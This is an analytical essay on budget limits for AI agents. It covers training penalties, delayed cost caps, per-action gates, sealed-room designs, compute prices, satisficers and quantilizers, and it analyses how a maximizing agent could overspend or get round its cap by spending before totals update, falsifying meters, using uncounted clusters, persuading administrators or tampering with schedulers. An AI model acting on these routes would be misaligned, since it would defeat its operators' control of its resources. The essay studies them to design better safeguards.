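*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, a paper from Apple and the University of Oxford, tries to improve on the prompt through training. The researchers used two small models, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Their main test was AppWorld, where an agent runs errands by writing code that operates simulated apps. They also used BabyAI, a grid world described in text. Depending on the experiment, the budget limited tokens, app calls or steps, and the agent saw its total and remaining budget at every turn.

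Before this training, the larger model completed 37 per cent of AppWorld tasks within a generous budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one 19 per cent. With token budgets, the larger model stayed within the limit less than half the time. Training that rewarded only success raised the success rate, but the agents still often exceeded their budgets and used similar amounts whatever the budget.

Penalties for overspending made a larger difference. To see why, suppose an agent has a 30 per cent chance of completing a task within its budget and an 80 per cent chance if it overspends by a fifth. The numbers are invented, but the researchers tested all four reward rules in the table.

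| Reward rule in training | Expected reward within budget | Expected reward for overspending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for success, whatever it costs | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| As above, minus half the fraction overspent | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Overspent runs score 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Overspent runs score −1 | 0.3 | −1 |

The first two rules reward overspending. When an agent has no chance of finishing within budget, it loses nothing by carrying on if overspending scores 0, but a score of −1 gives it a reason to stop. Scoring overspent runs at −1 generally produced the best compliance in the experiments, but it seems to have made agents more hesitant near the limit. Their success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points when overspent runs scored 0.

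What the agents learned carried over to budgets they had not trained on, harder AppWorld tasks and a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. They also learned to fit more into each step. With ten steps, three of the trained agents averaged about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32 steps. Although the prompt had advised this, it is another case of a cap limiting the unit it counts more than the work done.

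None of the rewards produced perfect compliance, and the researchers conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. Most of their comparisons also use one training run per method, in simulated environments.

Training changes how an agent behaves, including where nobody enforces the limit, while a gate (a check that an action must pass before it takes effect) changes only the agent's options. A well-trained agent may still overspend occasionally in any setting, but a gate enforces the limit on every action that passes through it, whatever the agent is inclined to do. One of the training methods ended every run at the limit, so all its training runs complied. The researchers warn that this compliance is not evidence that the agent has learned to stop without the cutoff.

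### Totals that arrive late

Many spending limits depend on adding up costs after the agent has incurred them. Microsoft, in an account of its cost-control system TokenOps, argues that a monthly budget cap cannot stop a runaway agent, because the run that overspent has already finished by the time the cap takes effect. That is a little too strong. A monthly cap would work if every charge reached it at once, so the real weakness is the delay. If an agent spends r dollars an hour under a cap of B dollars, and the total runs d hours behind, its spending can reach:

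B + r × d

If the recorded total lags by 12 hours, an agent spending $300 an hour can exceed its cap by $3,600. A maximizer that knew about the delay and had a use for the money would spend as fast as it could before the total caught up, so the operator would also need to limit the rate of spending.

A delay of that length is realistic. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns in its documentation that costs may exceed a customer's budget threshold before the notification arrives, because billing lags behind use. Waxell's *AI Agent Cost Controls* (2026) quotes the documentation as saying that updates occur up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Waxell sells software that checks agents' actions in advance, so it has an interest in making the alternatives look slow, but the figures are AWS's own.

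An episode in May 2026 shows how quickly an agent can run up a cloud bill. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that tried to scan DN42, a hobbyist network run by volunteers. On 9 May the agent asked the network's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. About a day later its operator stopped it because of the cost, then reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30 and asked for donations. The operator later said that AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894. The agent had reportedly deployed the same template repeatedly, duplicating servers and other paid services each time.

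According to Lan Tian, a series of charges to the operator's credit card finally drew attention to the problem. The story has not been independently confirmed, and the figures and explanation come from the operator. Waxell also notes that the public record does not show whether the operator had set a budget or an alert. The episode is therefore evidence of what can happen without a working limit, not evidence that a delayed cap failed. It also does not look like the behavior of a maximizer, since repeatedly deploying a template is an ordinary mistake. Still, an alert delayed by 8 to 12 hours could have arrived after much of the money had been spent.

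AWS also lets an account's owner set permissions and quotas that block a request for another server as soon as the agent makes it. These could have stopped the duplication early, but they do not account for how much a particular run has already spent.

### Checking each action first

To stop overspending within a run, a system needs an up-to-date total and a check before each purchase. In a test by Microsoft's developers, a research agent and a second agent that summarized its findings shared a budget of $2. At first, each agent ran in its own process and kept its own count, starting at zero, so together they could spend $4 while passing every check. The developers fixed this by moving the count into a shared ledger. The system now refuses a call, or shortens the permitted reply, if the call's maximum cost exceeds the remaining budget.

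Checking the shared ledger before every call takes time, so by default each process reads a local copy and updates the ledger just after the call. The copy can be slightly out of date, so two agents that make calls at the same moment could exceed the budget by a small amount. Operators can choose a strict limit instead, which adds a short delay to every call. In Microsoft's own test of 27 runs, TokenOps cut the average cost from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26, compared with no cost controls.

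*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu et al., 2026) describes a stricter design. Before each call to a language model, a gateway counts the tokens in the request and adds the maximum length of the reply. It reserves that many tokens from the budget and returns the unused ones afterwards. If 3,000 tokens remain and the next request contains 2,000 tokens and allows a reply of up to 1,500, the gateway refuses it because the total could reach 3,500. The actual reply might have been only 300 tokens long. The total can't exceed the cap, but the agent may have to stop with some of its budget unused.

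The design also makes it hard to obtain a fresh budget. Trusted software fixes the list of subtasks in advance and gives each a single allowance, which the agent can't renew by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask. An interrupted subtask can draw on a reserve shared by the whole run, but nothing can refill that reserve. If interruptions brought new allowances, an attacker could cause them to make the agent use more tokens, and a maximizer short of tokens would have a reason to do the same.

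Chen and colleagues tested the system mainly on simulated customer-service tasks. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash and no attack, the system succeeded in 76 per cent of tasks, the same as a matched agent without the limits, and used almost the same number of tokens. When an attacker made a tool return 512 kilobytes of repetitive text, the limits cut token use by 77 per cent. When the attacker inserted junk into up to four tool results per task, they cut token use by 22.5 per cent, but the success rate was 43 per cent, compared with 57 per cent without the limits. Strict enforcement can therefore end tasks that the agent would otherwise have finished.

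In all these tests, the attacker was an outsider who fed the agent bad data. No agent tried to defeat its own cap, and the design assumes that none could. The mathematical bound on tokens depends on every call going through the gateway and on the operator's platform holding the passwords and keys.

### What the agent can reach

A gateway has no effect on calls that go around it. Waxell admits that an agent with its own AWS credentials can bypass Waxell's product by contacting AWS directly. An operator who installs a gateway therefore has to take away those credentials too. A limit on calls to language models would not have helped in the DN42 episode, because the agent spent the money on servers.

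For the research agent, the operator could withdraw its account on the neighbouring cluster, its email access and its permission to change the scheduler's settings. More drastically, the operator could run the agent on a computer with no network connection and cut the power on Friday evening. The agent would then have only that computer's hardware, and it couldn't obtain another hour by persuading an administrator to change a setting. This works only if the operator has found every connection, and a more capable agent may find one that the operator missed, as in Omohundro's arms race. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had got into the systems of outside organizations, so operators cannot assume that enforcement will work.

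### An agent with nothing to gain outside

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter went further in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), designing an agent that has no incentive to seek anything beyond its limits. The agent works in episodes, each with a maximum length, and maximizes only the reward it will receive before the current episode ends. A human operator sits with it in a sealed room, communicates with it through a computer and gives it rewards. The operator can leave at any time, but opening the door ends the episode.

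Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to leave the room and rent a thousand more GPUs. Opening the door ends the episode, so the GPUs would arrive too late to raise the reward in that episode, and the agent doesn't maximize reward from later ones. Even if the plan were certain to work, the agent would gain nothing and would lose any reward it could still have earned before the door opened.

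A scheduler that blocks the research agent leaves it with what Everitt and colleagues call value of control, meaning the agent would still benefit from having more control. The agent in the sealed room would do no better even if it could choose what happened outside after the episode began. The sealed-room design therefore removes the incentive to influence the outside world, while the scheduler only stops the agent from acting on its incentive. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter present their design as an exception to the thesis that a very capable AI would seek power by default.

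The argument holds only if the room is sealed, so that nothing the agent does can affect its reward through the outside world during the episode. An operator with a phone, for example, could rent the GPUs without opening the door. The agent must also care only about the current episode. If it valued next week's rewards, it could gain by sending the operator out to prepare for them.

The harder part of the proof is about what the agent believes. Nobody tells it where its rewards come from, so it has to work this out from experience, and several explanations may fit equally well. Its reward might be whatever the operator enters in the room, or whatever the computer's records show an hour after the door opens. As long as nobody has altered the records, both predict the same rewards. But an agent that believed the second explanation would have a reason to get someone to change the records later,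 and so to influence the world outside.

To keep the agent from believing that outside events affect its reward, the design favours explanations that need less computer memory. The proof assumes that any accurate explanation in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than the true one, because it also has to keep track of those events. It also assumes that the agent considers the true explanation from the start. If both assumptions hold, the designers can make the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless explanations as close to 1 as they like by making the preference for low memory use strong enough.

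The word "eventually" is important because the theorem gives no time limit and does not guarantee that the agent will be harmless in the meantime. The agent is also a theoretical construction that considers far too many possible explanations for a real computer to handle. A practical system would have to approximate it, and the proof would not automatically cover the approximation.

The agent still maximizes inside the room. It may flatter or mislead the operator to get a higher reward, and if the scheduler's controls are in the room, it may have as much reason as before to tamper with them. The arrangement also suits only work that can be done inside the room. That would include the research agent's job if its data and GPUs were there, but not negotiating with suppliers.

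### Chance, cost and gain

The break-even rule for lifting a cap depends on the chance of success, p, and on the values of carrying on (V), succeeding (W) and failing (F). The different ways of holding a cap change different parts of that calculation. Here is what they do when the research agent has 100 GPU-hours and could use 200, so that V is 22.36 and W is 31.62:

| How the cap holds | What changes | Effect on a maximizer |
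|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | Nothing, if the agent ranks plans by accuracy alone | It uses 200 hours |
| Trained in | The gain, if the agent comes to value overspent work at zero | W falls to 0, so it stays at 100 hours |
| Totalled afterwards | The cost of failure, if the operator discards overspent work | It overspends only if its chance of escaping notice is above 71% |
| Checked before each action, or other routes closed | The chance of success | p falls, but W is still 31.62 |
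| Sealed room, with reward only within the episode | The gain from influencing anything outside | W is no higher than V, so no value of p is high enough |

A total that arrives late deters the agent only if the operator can still take away something the agent values. The research agent is trying to get its model accepted, so the threat of losing the model may deter it. A large bill does not deter an agent whose objective does not include its operator's money.

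Checking each action has a different gap, because a maximizer keeps trying if it loses nothing when an action is refused. It might submit 10,000 jobs in case the scheduler lets one through by mistake. Even if the scheduler refuses them all, the rest of the department may have to wait while it does so. The agent would then have done harm by acting on an incentive that enforcement was supposed to make harmless.

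The operator can deal with this by deducting GPU-hours for each attempt as well as making attempts unlikely to succeed. With a deduction of five GPU-hours, the threshold is about 6 per cent, so a scheduler that the agent could beat only 1 per cent of the time would deter it. An agent that submitted one job too many because it had miscounted its hours would lose the same amount.

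## Writing the limit into the task: prices and thresholds

A scheduler stops the research agent from using a 101st GPU-hour, but the agent would still gain from having one. The operator could instead write the task so that the extra hour is worth nothing to the agent. A maximizer would then stop at 100 hours by choice, even if the scheduler were broken.

### When harder optimization means less waste

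Writers on AI risk have often treated strong optimization as a danger in itself. In the 2019 report, Drexler replied that their worry is usually about open-ended objectives pursued with few limits on resources. Strong optimization can instead reduce the danger if the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and penalizes both the system's use of resources and its effects outside the task.

Distant and long-term effects add nothing to the score if the objective is bounded, so the system has no reason to aim for them, though it may still cause them by accident. If side effects also lower the score, a system that optimizes harder does more to avoid them.

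This holds for the research agent. Suppose the operator has no use for more than 20 points and deducts a little for each GPU-hour. An agent that divides its time equally between cleaning and training needs 89 hours to reach 20 points, while one that finds the best split needs 80, so the better optimizer uses less compute.

The same is true of the shared file server. If the operator deducts the 0.01 points that the department loses from each extra request, a careless agent might still leave a few hundred running, but a strict maximizer would remove them all.

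Much of Drexler's argument is about developers optimizing a system rather than a system optimizing its plans. Engineers leave out whatever a job doesn't need, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Drexler expects AI systems to lack unneeded abilities too when developers charge enough for computation, and writes that well-optimized components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Working out a strange scheme takes computation, so a system trained under such a charge may lack the means to think of one. Developers can choose the charge to shape the system, so it need not match the real cost of computation.

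General-purpose language models weaken this part of the argument. A developer spreads the cost of one model over thousands of tasks, so a skill that is useless for one job is still worth training for the others. The research agent can write a persuasive email to an administrator whether or not its job requires one.

The condition about side effects is also hard to meet, because someone has to assign a penalty to each effect. Drexler suggests training models on large collections of human opinions to predict what people would approve of. Such a model could predict disapproval of an effect that nobody had thought to list. But if the agent's score depended on these predictions, a maximizer would favour plans that the model wrongly predicted people would approve of.

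### Charging for each hour

The simplest cost is a compute penalty, here a fixed price per GPU-hour. With the best split, B hours are worth √(5B) points, so at a price of λ points per hour the agent maximizes:

√(5B) − λB

The best B is 5/(4λ²). To get 100 hours, the operator sets λ to the shadow price at 100 hours, which is about 0.112.

| Hours used | Value of the work | Charge | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
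| 25 | 11.18 | 2.80 | 8.39 |
| 100 | 22.36 | 11.18 | 11.18 |
| 200 | 31.62 | 22.36 | 9.26 |
| 400 | 44.72 | 44.72 | 0 |

The agent uses the same 100 hours as it would under the cap, but another hour would no longer raise its score. If an administrator offered it 100 more, it would leave them unused, because using them would lower its score from 11.18 to 9.26. It therefore has no reason to request more hours or tamper with a scheduler that limits them.

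A price can also stop the agent from repeatedly checking a finished model to become more certain about it. If the operator deducts 0.2 percentage points of success for each hour used, only the first two checks gain more than the deduction, so the agent stops with eight of its ten hours unused.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a more general reason why a price works where it applies. In the paper's model, an agent takes any action that increases its resources unless its objective gives it a specific reason not to. Unlike a cap, a price gives the agent such a reason.

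The operator has to know a lot to choose the right price. If a new dataset doubled the value of every hour, an agent charged 0.112 points per hour would use 400 hours, while a capped agent would still use 100. Without the 20-point ceiling, better planning can also increase the agent's use of compute. At the same price, an agent that splits its time equally uses 90 hours, while one that finds the best split uses 100 because it gains more from each hour. Drexler's saving therefore depends on both the bounded objective and the charge.

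### What the price leaves open

As with any compute penalty, the agent gains from falsifying the record. Hiding its 100 hours would raise its score by 11.2 points. If it could hide any number of hours and the cluster had 1,000 available, it would use them all and score 70.7 points, a gain of 59.5. An agent under a cap gains only 48.4 points from using the same 1,000 hours, because its first 100 hours were never penalized.

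The price therefore gives an agent more reason to attack the meter than it had to attack the cap. If a failed attempt scores zero, trying to get all 1,000 hours is worthwhile for a capped agent only if its chance of success is at least 32 per cent. For an agent that pays by the hour, the threshold is only 16 per cent, because it has less to lose and ends up with the same amount if it succeeds. The operator can also enforce a cap of, say, 150 hours. An agent that pays honestly never reaches that cap, so it has no reason to attack it, and an agent that fools the meter still can't exceed it.

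Uncounted resources are still free under a price, but the agent uses them differently than under a cap. Under the cap, 100 free hours on the neighbouring department's cluster brought its total to 200. Under the price, the agent uses those hours in place of its own and stops at 100 in total, because another hour of its own isn't worth the charge. The price keeps the job to its intended size as long as the neighbours have no more than 100 free hours. If they have 1,000, the agent uses all 1,000.

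The agent may also use counted resources to reach an uncounted supply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that needs some resources at first but later recovers them, such as building solar panels that eventually produce as much energy as was spent on them. If copying data to the neighbouring cluster takes five counted hours, the agent loses 0.56 points and avoids losing 11.18.

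Penalizing side effects creates a further difficulty, because a maximizer will also make the penalty as small as it can. The harder it works at this, the more likely it is to find a flaw in how side effects are measured. Suppose the operator penalizes the agent for any change in the department's waiting time for files, compared with the day before. The agent drops its own extra requests, as intended. But if a colleague starts a large job that slows the server, the agent can improve its score by getting that job cancelled. Even with a better measure, it might spend hours removing the last trace of an effect that nobody would notice.

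### Accepting any plan that is good enough

A threshold rule changes how the agent chooses, but the objective can stay the same. The agent accepts any plan whose expected result is good enough and doesn't have to look for a better one. Herbert Simon called this satisficing. The operator might tell the research agent to accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of producing a model that reaches 75 per cent accuracy. After 90 hours, the agent is 99 per cent sure that the finished model reaches that accuracy, so the rule lets it hand the model over and stop.

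It matters whether the limit applies to the objective or to its expected value. In Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a satisficer has a target of 9 expected paperclips. It meets this target once it assigns a 90 per cent probability to having made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. A commenter on the post compared this agent with one whose objective stops rising at 9 paperclips, and proposed a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which the two agents would value differently.

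| Plan | Expected number of paperclips | Expected value if paperclips beyond 9 count for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Make 9 for certain | 9 | 9 |
| Make 10 with a 90% chance | 9 | 8.1 |
| Make 10¹⁰¹ with a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

Armstrong's satisficer can accept any of the three options, including the gamble, which will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent that maximizes the capped objective ignores the gamble and makes nine paperclips, but it also keeps recounting them. The operator's 95 per cent rule combines the two limits. Extra accuracy earns no credit, so a small chance of a very accurate model fails the test, and extra certainty isn't required.

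But the rule still permits a plan that commandeers every computer in the building and has a 99.999 per cent chance of success. It ranks that plan equal to stopping now, so something else has to decide between them. If the agent takes the first acceptable plan it thinks of, the outcome depends on the order in which it thinks of them. If it takes the plan that uses the fewest GPU-hours, it is minimizing only the hours that are counted, and will shift work to the neighbouring cluster whenever it can.

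A threshold can also force an agent to break its cap. Suppose the threshold is an 85 per cent chance of success and the cap is 100 hours. At the start of the job, thorough tuning has an 80 per cent chance of success, which is too low. Running both methods has a 90 per cent chance, which is high enough, but needs 200 hours. If the agent can try to get the cap raised and fall back on thorough tuning if refused, this plan meets the threshold whenever the attempt has at least an even chance of working. A maximizer might reject such an attempt as too risky if failure had serious consequences, but here the agent has no other option that meets the threshold. The operator has to set a threshold that the agent can meet within its cap.

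### Satisficers that turn into maximizers

Armstrong mainly objects that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may become a maximizer. For any objective, a maximizer would do at least as well in expectation as a satisficer, unless other agents punish maximizers. If the task needs a complicated plan and self-rewriting is easy, becoming a maximizer may be the easiest way for the satisficer to reach its threshold. Commenters added that an agent unable to rewrite itself could build a maximizer to do the work, and that this maximizer might keep going after the satisficer was satisfied.

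The first version of the argument shows that the rule permits a satisficer to rewrite itself as a maximizer. In a game-show example from the comments, the rule requires it. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips, enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and receive 10. Sally knows that she would take the 9, because 9 meets her target. As a satisficer, she therefore expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer, she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected total to 9, so rewriting herself is her only acceptable choice.

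Another commenter replied that Sally could avoid this by choosing a strategy for the whole game at the outset, which would let her commit to refusing the 9 without any rewriting. Armstrong noted that she would still behave exactly like a maximizer in the game. The example depends on a target that she can only just reach, since with a target of 8 she could accept any offer.

One apparent repair is to require that the expected result never later fall below the threshold. Armstrong pointed out in the comments that an agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, since it would then receive no evidence that lowered its estimate. The research agent could avoid such evidence by handing in a model it believed had a 96 per cent chance of success and running no more tests.

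A separate objection is about goals in general. The 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues was about optimal policies, but the symmetry behind it also applies to threshold rules. Suppose an agent can bring about one of three results, only two of which need extra compute. We can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the results in every possible order, and compare a maximizer with an agent that picks at random among results worth at least 4.

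| Value of the result that needs no extra compute | Maximizer seeks extra compute | Threshold agent seeks extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 67% | 67% |

The threshold agent is more restrained when the modest result is good enough but not the best. It is less restrained when the modest result is the best, because it may still seek extra compute for no benefit. These effects cancel out on average. Lowering the threshold further doesn't change the average, because two of the three results still need extra compute.

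The average counts every goal equally, though, and operators don't choose goals at random. An operator who knows that the modest result is good enough can also tell the agent to prefer it, which breaks the symmetry. The table shows that a threshold alone doesn't keep an agent's resource use modest, so the restraint has to come from how the agent chooses among the acceptable plans.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

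Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the alignment of advanced AI, proposed a rule for that choice. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced her design, the quantilizer, as a safer alternative to maximizers. Her example of the problem with maximizers is one told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

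A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, meaning a process that already produces plans of tolerable safety, such as the plans that human engineers would draw up for the same job. It ranks those plans by the expected value of its objective, keeps the best fraction q of them, and picks one of these at random. Write b(p) for the chance that the engineers would produce plan p. The quantilizer's chance of picking it is:

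Q(p) = b(p)/q if p is in the best fraction q, and 0 otherwise

No plan is ever more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the engineers. If h(p) is the harm a plan does, and is never negative, it follows that:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the engineers

The bound holds even if nobody can say which plans are harmful or what the harm would be. To see how much accuracy is lost under the bound, suppose engineers might draw up any of 1,000 plans, each equally likely. One plan gives 85 per cent accuracy but does 1,000 points of harm by crashing the file server. Nine harmless plans give 80 per cent, 90 give 77 per cent and the other 900 give 73 per cent.

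| Rule | Expected accuracy | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a random engineer (q = 1) | 73.4% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 77.4% | 1% | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 80.5% | 10% | 100 |
| Maximizer | 85% | 100% | 1,000 |

A smaller q increases both accuracy and risk. At q = 0.1, the agent is 7.6 points less accurate than the maximizer, and the harmful plan becomes a hundred times less likely. The agent also can't use a brilliant and harmless plan that engineers would almost never think of, because the rule can't distinguish it from a brilliant and harmful one.

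This also limits the agent's attempts to raise its cap. If one engineer in 20 would ask an administrator for more hours, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 asks at most half the time. If one engineer in a million would tamper with the scheduler, the quantilizer tampers with it in at most one job in 100,000. It also rarely builds a maximizer if engineers rarely do, which answers Armstrong's objection better than a simple threshold can.

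The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If engineers' ordinary plans carry a small risk of disaster, ten times that risk may be too much. Operators can also undo the protection without noticing, by rerunning the agent until a plan achieves something. If nine draws in ten achieve nothing and every harmful plan achieves something, the operator is ten times as likely to end up with a harmful plan as with a single draw.

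The bound also covers only one choice at a time. If the agent quantilizes each of ten successive decisions at q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can be up to ten billion times as likely as it was among the engineers. Choosing one complete plan at the start keeps the factor at ten but leaves the agent less able to respond to surprises.

Jobst Heitzig and collaborators have worked on aspiration-based agents, which try to make their expected result meet a target or fall within a range. Unlike under a threshold rule, overshooting also counts as failure. However, a plan with a tiny chance of making an enormous number of paperclips can have an expected value of exactly 9, so these agents also need a way to rule out unsafe plans that meet the target.

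### Limits in the developers' own rules

Prices, thresholds and quantilizers all require a score that the agent uses to rank its plans. Companies mostly give their language models written instructions about conduct and train the models to follow them. The main example is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The October 2025 version gives its rules on goals, scope and side effects the highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers can override them.

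One rule forbids models to adopt goals of their own, including self-preservation, evading shutdown, and accumulating compute, data, credentials or other resources. Models may consider these only where doing so is strictly instrumental to following instructions. On its own, this rule would do little about the research agent, which seeks extra hours for an entirely instrumental reason, to use them on the operator's model.

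The rule about scope, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date to September 2025, addresses that case. The notes compare the model to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. The model and user agree on which sub-goals the model may pursue, how much time, money and access it may use, and when it must stop and ask. If a wider scope would give much better results, the model should say so and ask for approval. It must not exceed the scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. It also must not acquire resources, start sub-agents or modify itself unless applicable instructions explicitly authorize it.

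Part of this is an ordinary cap. OpenAI suggests recording the scope with fields for the latest time, maximum cost and permitted tools, so software can check them. Every scope must also include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. Before starting, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a time limit of 24 hours.

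The remaining rules cover what a numerical cap can't. They would bar the research agent from the neighbouring cluster unless its scope included that cluster, even though the scheduler doesn't count hours used there. An administrator's permission would not be enough to raise the cap, because only the original user or developer can approve a wider scope. Any helpers would work under the agent's scope, so starting three would not give it three new allowances.

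The rules also apply inside the budget. OpenAI tells its models to keep each action proportionate to the task and to prefer approaches that cause little disruption, including to people who aren't users. These rules would protect the department's access to its files. They also weigh against the tenth check, because OpenAI counts even the time and money a user spends on generating text as a side effect. On the London trip, a model that followed them would book a suitable hotel and leave the rest of the $4,000 unspent, whereas a maximizer of comfort would spend it all.

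OpenAI has revised the document since October 2025. Its release notes list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenage users, false premises and clarity about what models can do, but no change to the rules on scope.

This breadth brings vagueness, because "proportionate" has no unit and two sensible people could disagree about whether 200 extra requests to a file server are too many. OpenAI also expects its models to fill in details that instructions leave out while carefully controlling side effects, so much depends on the model's judgment. A platform can check cost and time automatically, but someone has to look at what the model did to decide whether it was proportionate.

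Like a budget stated in a prompt, a written rule works only if training has made the model inclined to follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

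## Whether trained AI systems behave like maximizers under a budget

Companies train a language model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output scores well on training tasks. They don't write down an objective and add a routine that finds the best plan, so if the finished model ranks plans at all, it does so as a by-product of training. The objection to caps applies to the model only as far as training has made it resemble a maximizer.

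### What training selects for

Drexler argues that trained AI systems do not, by default, closely resemble maximizers under a budget. *The Resource Frame*, an essay Drexler revised in January 2026, compares machine learning with evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that dies too early passes nothing on, so all its other traits depend on survival. Machine learning selects parameters, model designs and training methods by how well the resulting system does its tasks. Nothing in that process rewards a system for continuing to exist or for holding resources for its own use. Developers can also copy, update and restart a model, so it doesn't need a drive to do these things for itself. Drexler thinks this usually produces a system that applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

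On this account, the research agent has no use for GPU-hours after it hands over its model on Friday. Drexler adds that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it would then play no more games, but ordinary chess training doesn't give a system the goal of playing more games.

*The Resource Frame* describes several ways such goals could still arise. Language models learn from text by and about people who seek money, power and survival, and can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them. Reinforcement learning, designs that keep a goal in place over time, and companies that use AI to maximize profit can also produce goal-directed behavior. Drexler thinks developers can change such patterns more easily than they could change something like an evolved drive. He also accepts as "correct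 given their conditions" the arguments that most final goals give an agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources. The main condition is that the system acts on a final goal rather than only reasoning about one.

A capped agent may meet that condition for the length of a single job. The prompt in Vending-Bench, for example, gives the agent a final goal for one simulated year. The objection requires only that the agent prefer the most accurate plan while the job lasts, and training for task performance pushes a model towards that preference. Drexler's argument is therefore strong against the claim that an agent would hoard compute from one job to the next, but much weaker against the claim that it would overload a file server to improve its results on the current job.

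### Agents with unknown goals

Several philosophers have asked what an agent would do if we knew nothing about its goals. Gallow supposes that the agent's desires are drawn at random and shows that it is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, because every set of desires that favours one has an equally likely mirror image that favours the other. Such an agent would be as likely to choose a plan that exceeds its cap as one that stays within it.

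When the agent has more options or makes a series of choices, it is biased towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers it a different prize on each of five days, and taking one ends the game. If each prize is equally likely to be the one it wants most, the agent waits on the first day 80 per cent of the time. A research agent that could either hand over its model or keep four other ways of finishing open would likewise usually carry on. This is not a bias towards safety or resources. Gallow's agent would often rather play Russian roulette, with another choice each time it survived, than take a safe option that ended the game. The agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires, because with different desires it would make choices that it now likes less.

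Gallow also considers agents that may care about how they get a result as well as about the result itself. With n options, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being such an agent's favourite. If the research agent can keep to its cap, ask for more hours or tamper with the scheduler, the chance that it prefers tampering is at least 25 per cent. This figure assumes total ignorance of the agent's desires, so it can't be used to infer what any particular language model prefers.

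Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a result more favourable to the objection. His agents maximize expected value and care only about final outcomes. He describes a position by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about from it. If one position's set contains all of another's and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position with the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

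If an agent can raise its cap without giving anything up, the higher cap enlarges its set in the first sense, because every old plan remains available. It enlarges the set in the second sense only if more compute would help with every goal, and Tarsney grants that this assumption is quite an idealization.

Gallow's even odds apply to a choice between two fixed plans, whereas Tarsney compares positions from which the agent can still choose among several plans. It also matters whether the agent can care about the cap itself. An agent that cares only about the finished model has no reason to refuse free hours, but one trained to be averse to exceeding limits may refuse them. Tarsney considers such aversions and suggests that an agent whose preferences we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. But a developer who has trained a model to respect limits knows something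 about its preferences and can test whether the training worked.

Even for agents that care only about outcomes, we often can't say which of two positions gives more power. A version of Tarsney's proof with four possible outcomes shows why. Suppose an administrator offers the research agent one of two kinds of help. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. The table gives the agent's chance of getting what it wants.

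| Agent's goal | Rule one outcome out | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the only bad outcome | 100% | 83% |
| Reach the only good outcome | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please takes the first offer, while one that is hard to please takes the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict how agents with random goals will choose. Someone who doesn't know an agent's goal can predict that it will usually accept free GPU-hours, but not whether it will give up time, goodwill or a safe result to get them. A hundred more GPU-hours give an agent far less than near-absolute power, which is the ability to bring about nearly any outcome. Tarsney expects the theory to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining that much power, because it is attractive under almost any goal.

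### Useful to have, but not worth taking

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses Gallow's warning that an agent may not pursue something useful to it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The shadow price of a GPU-hour measures only how much another hour would improve the model's accuracy, so an agent that also values its operator's instructions might not take the extra hour.

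Thorstad also disputes what a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues shows about real agents. The theorem counts the ways of swapping an agent's values around, but Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has. A person who helps an old lady across the street would rob her under some swapped set of values, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have turned out that way.

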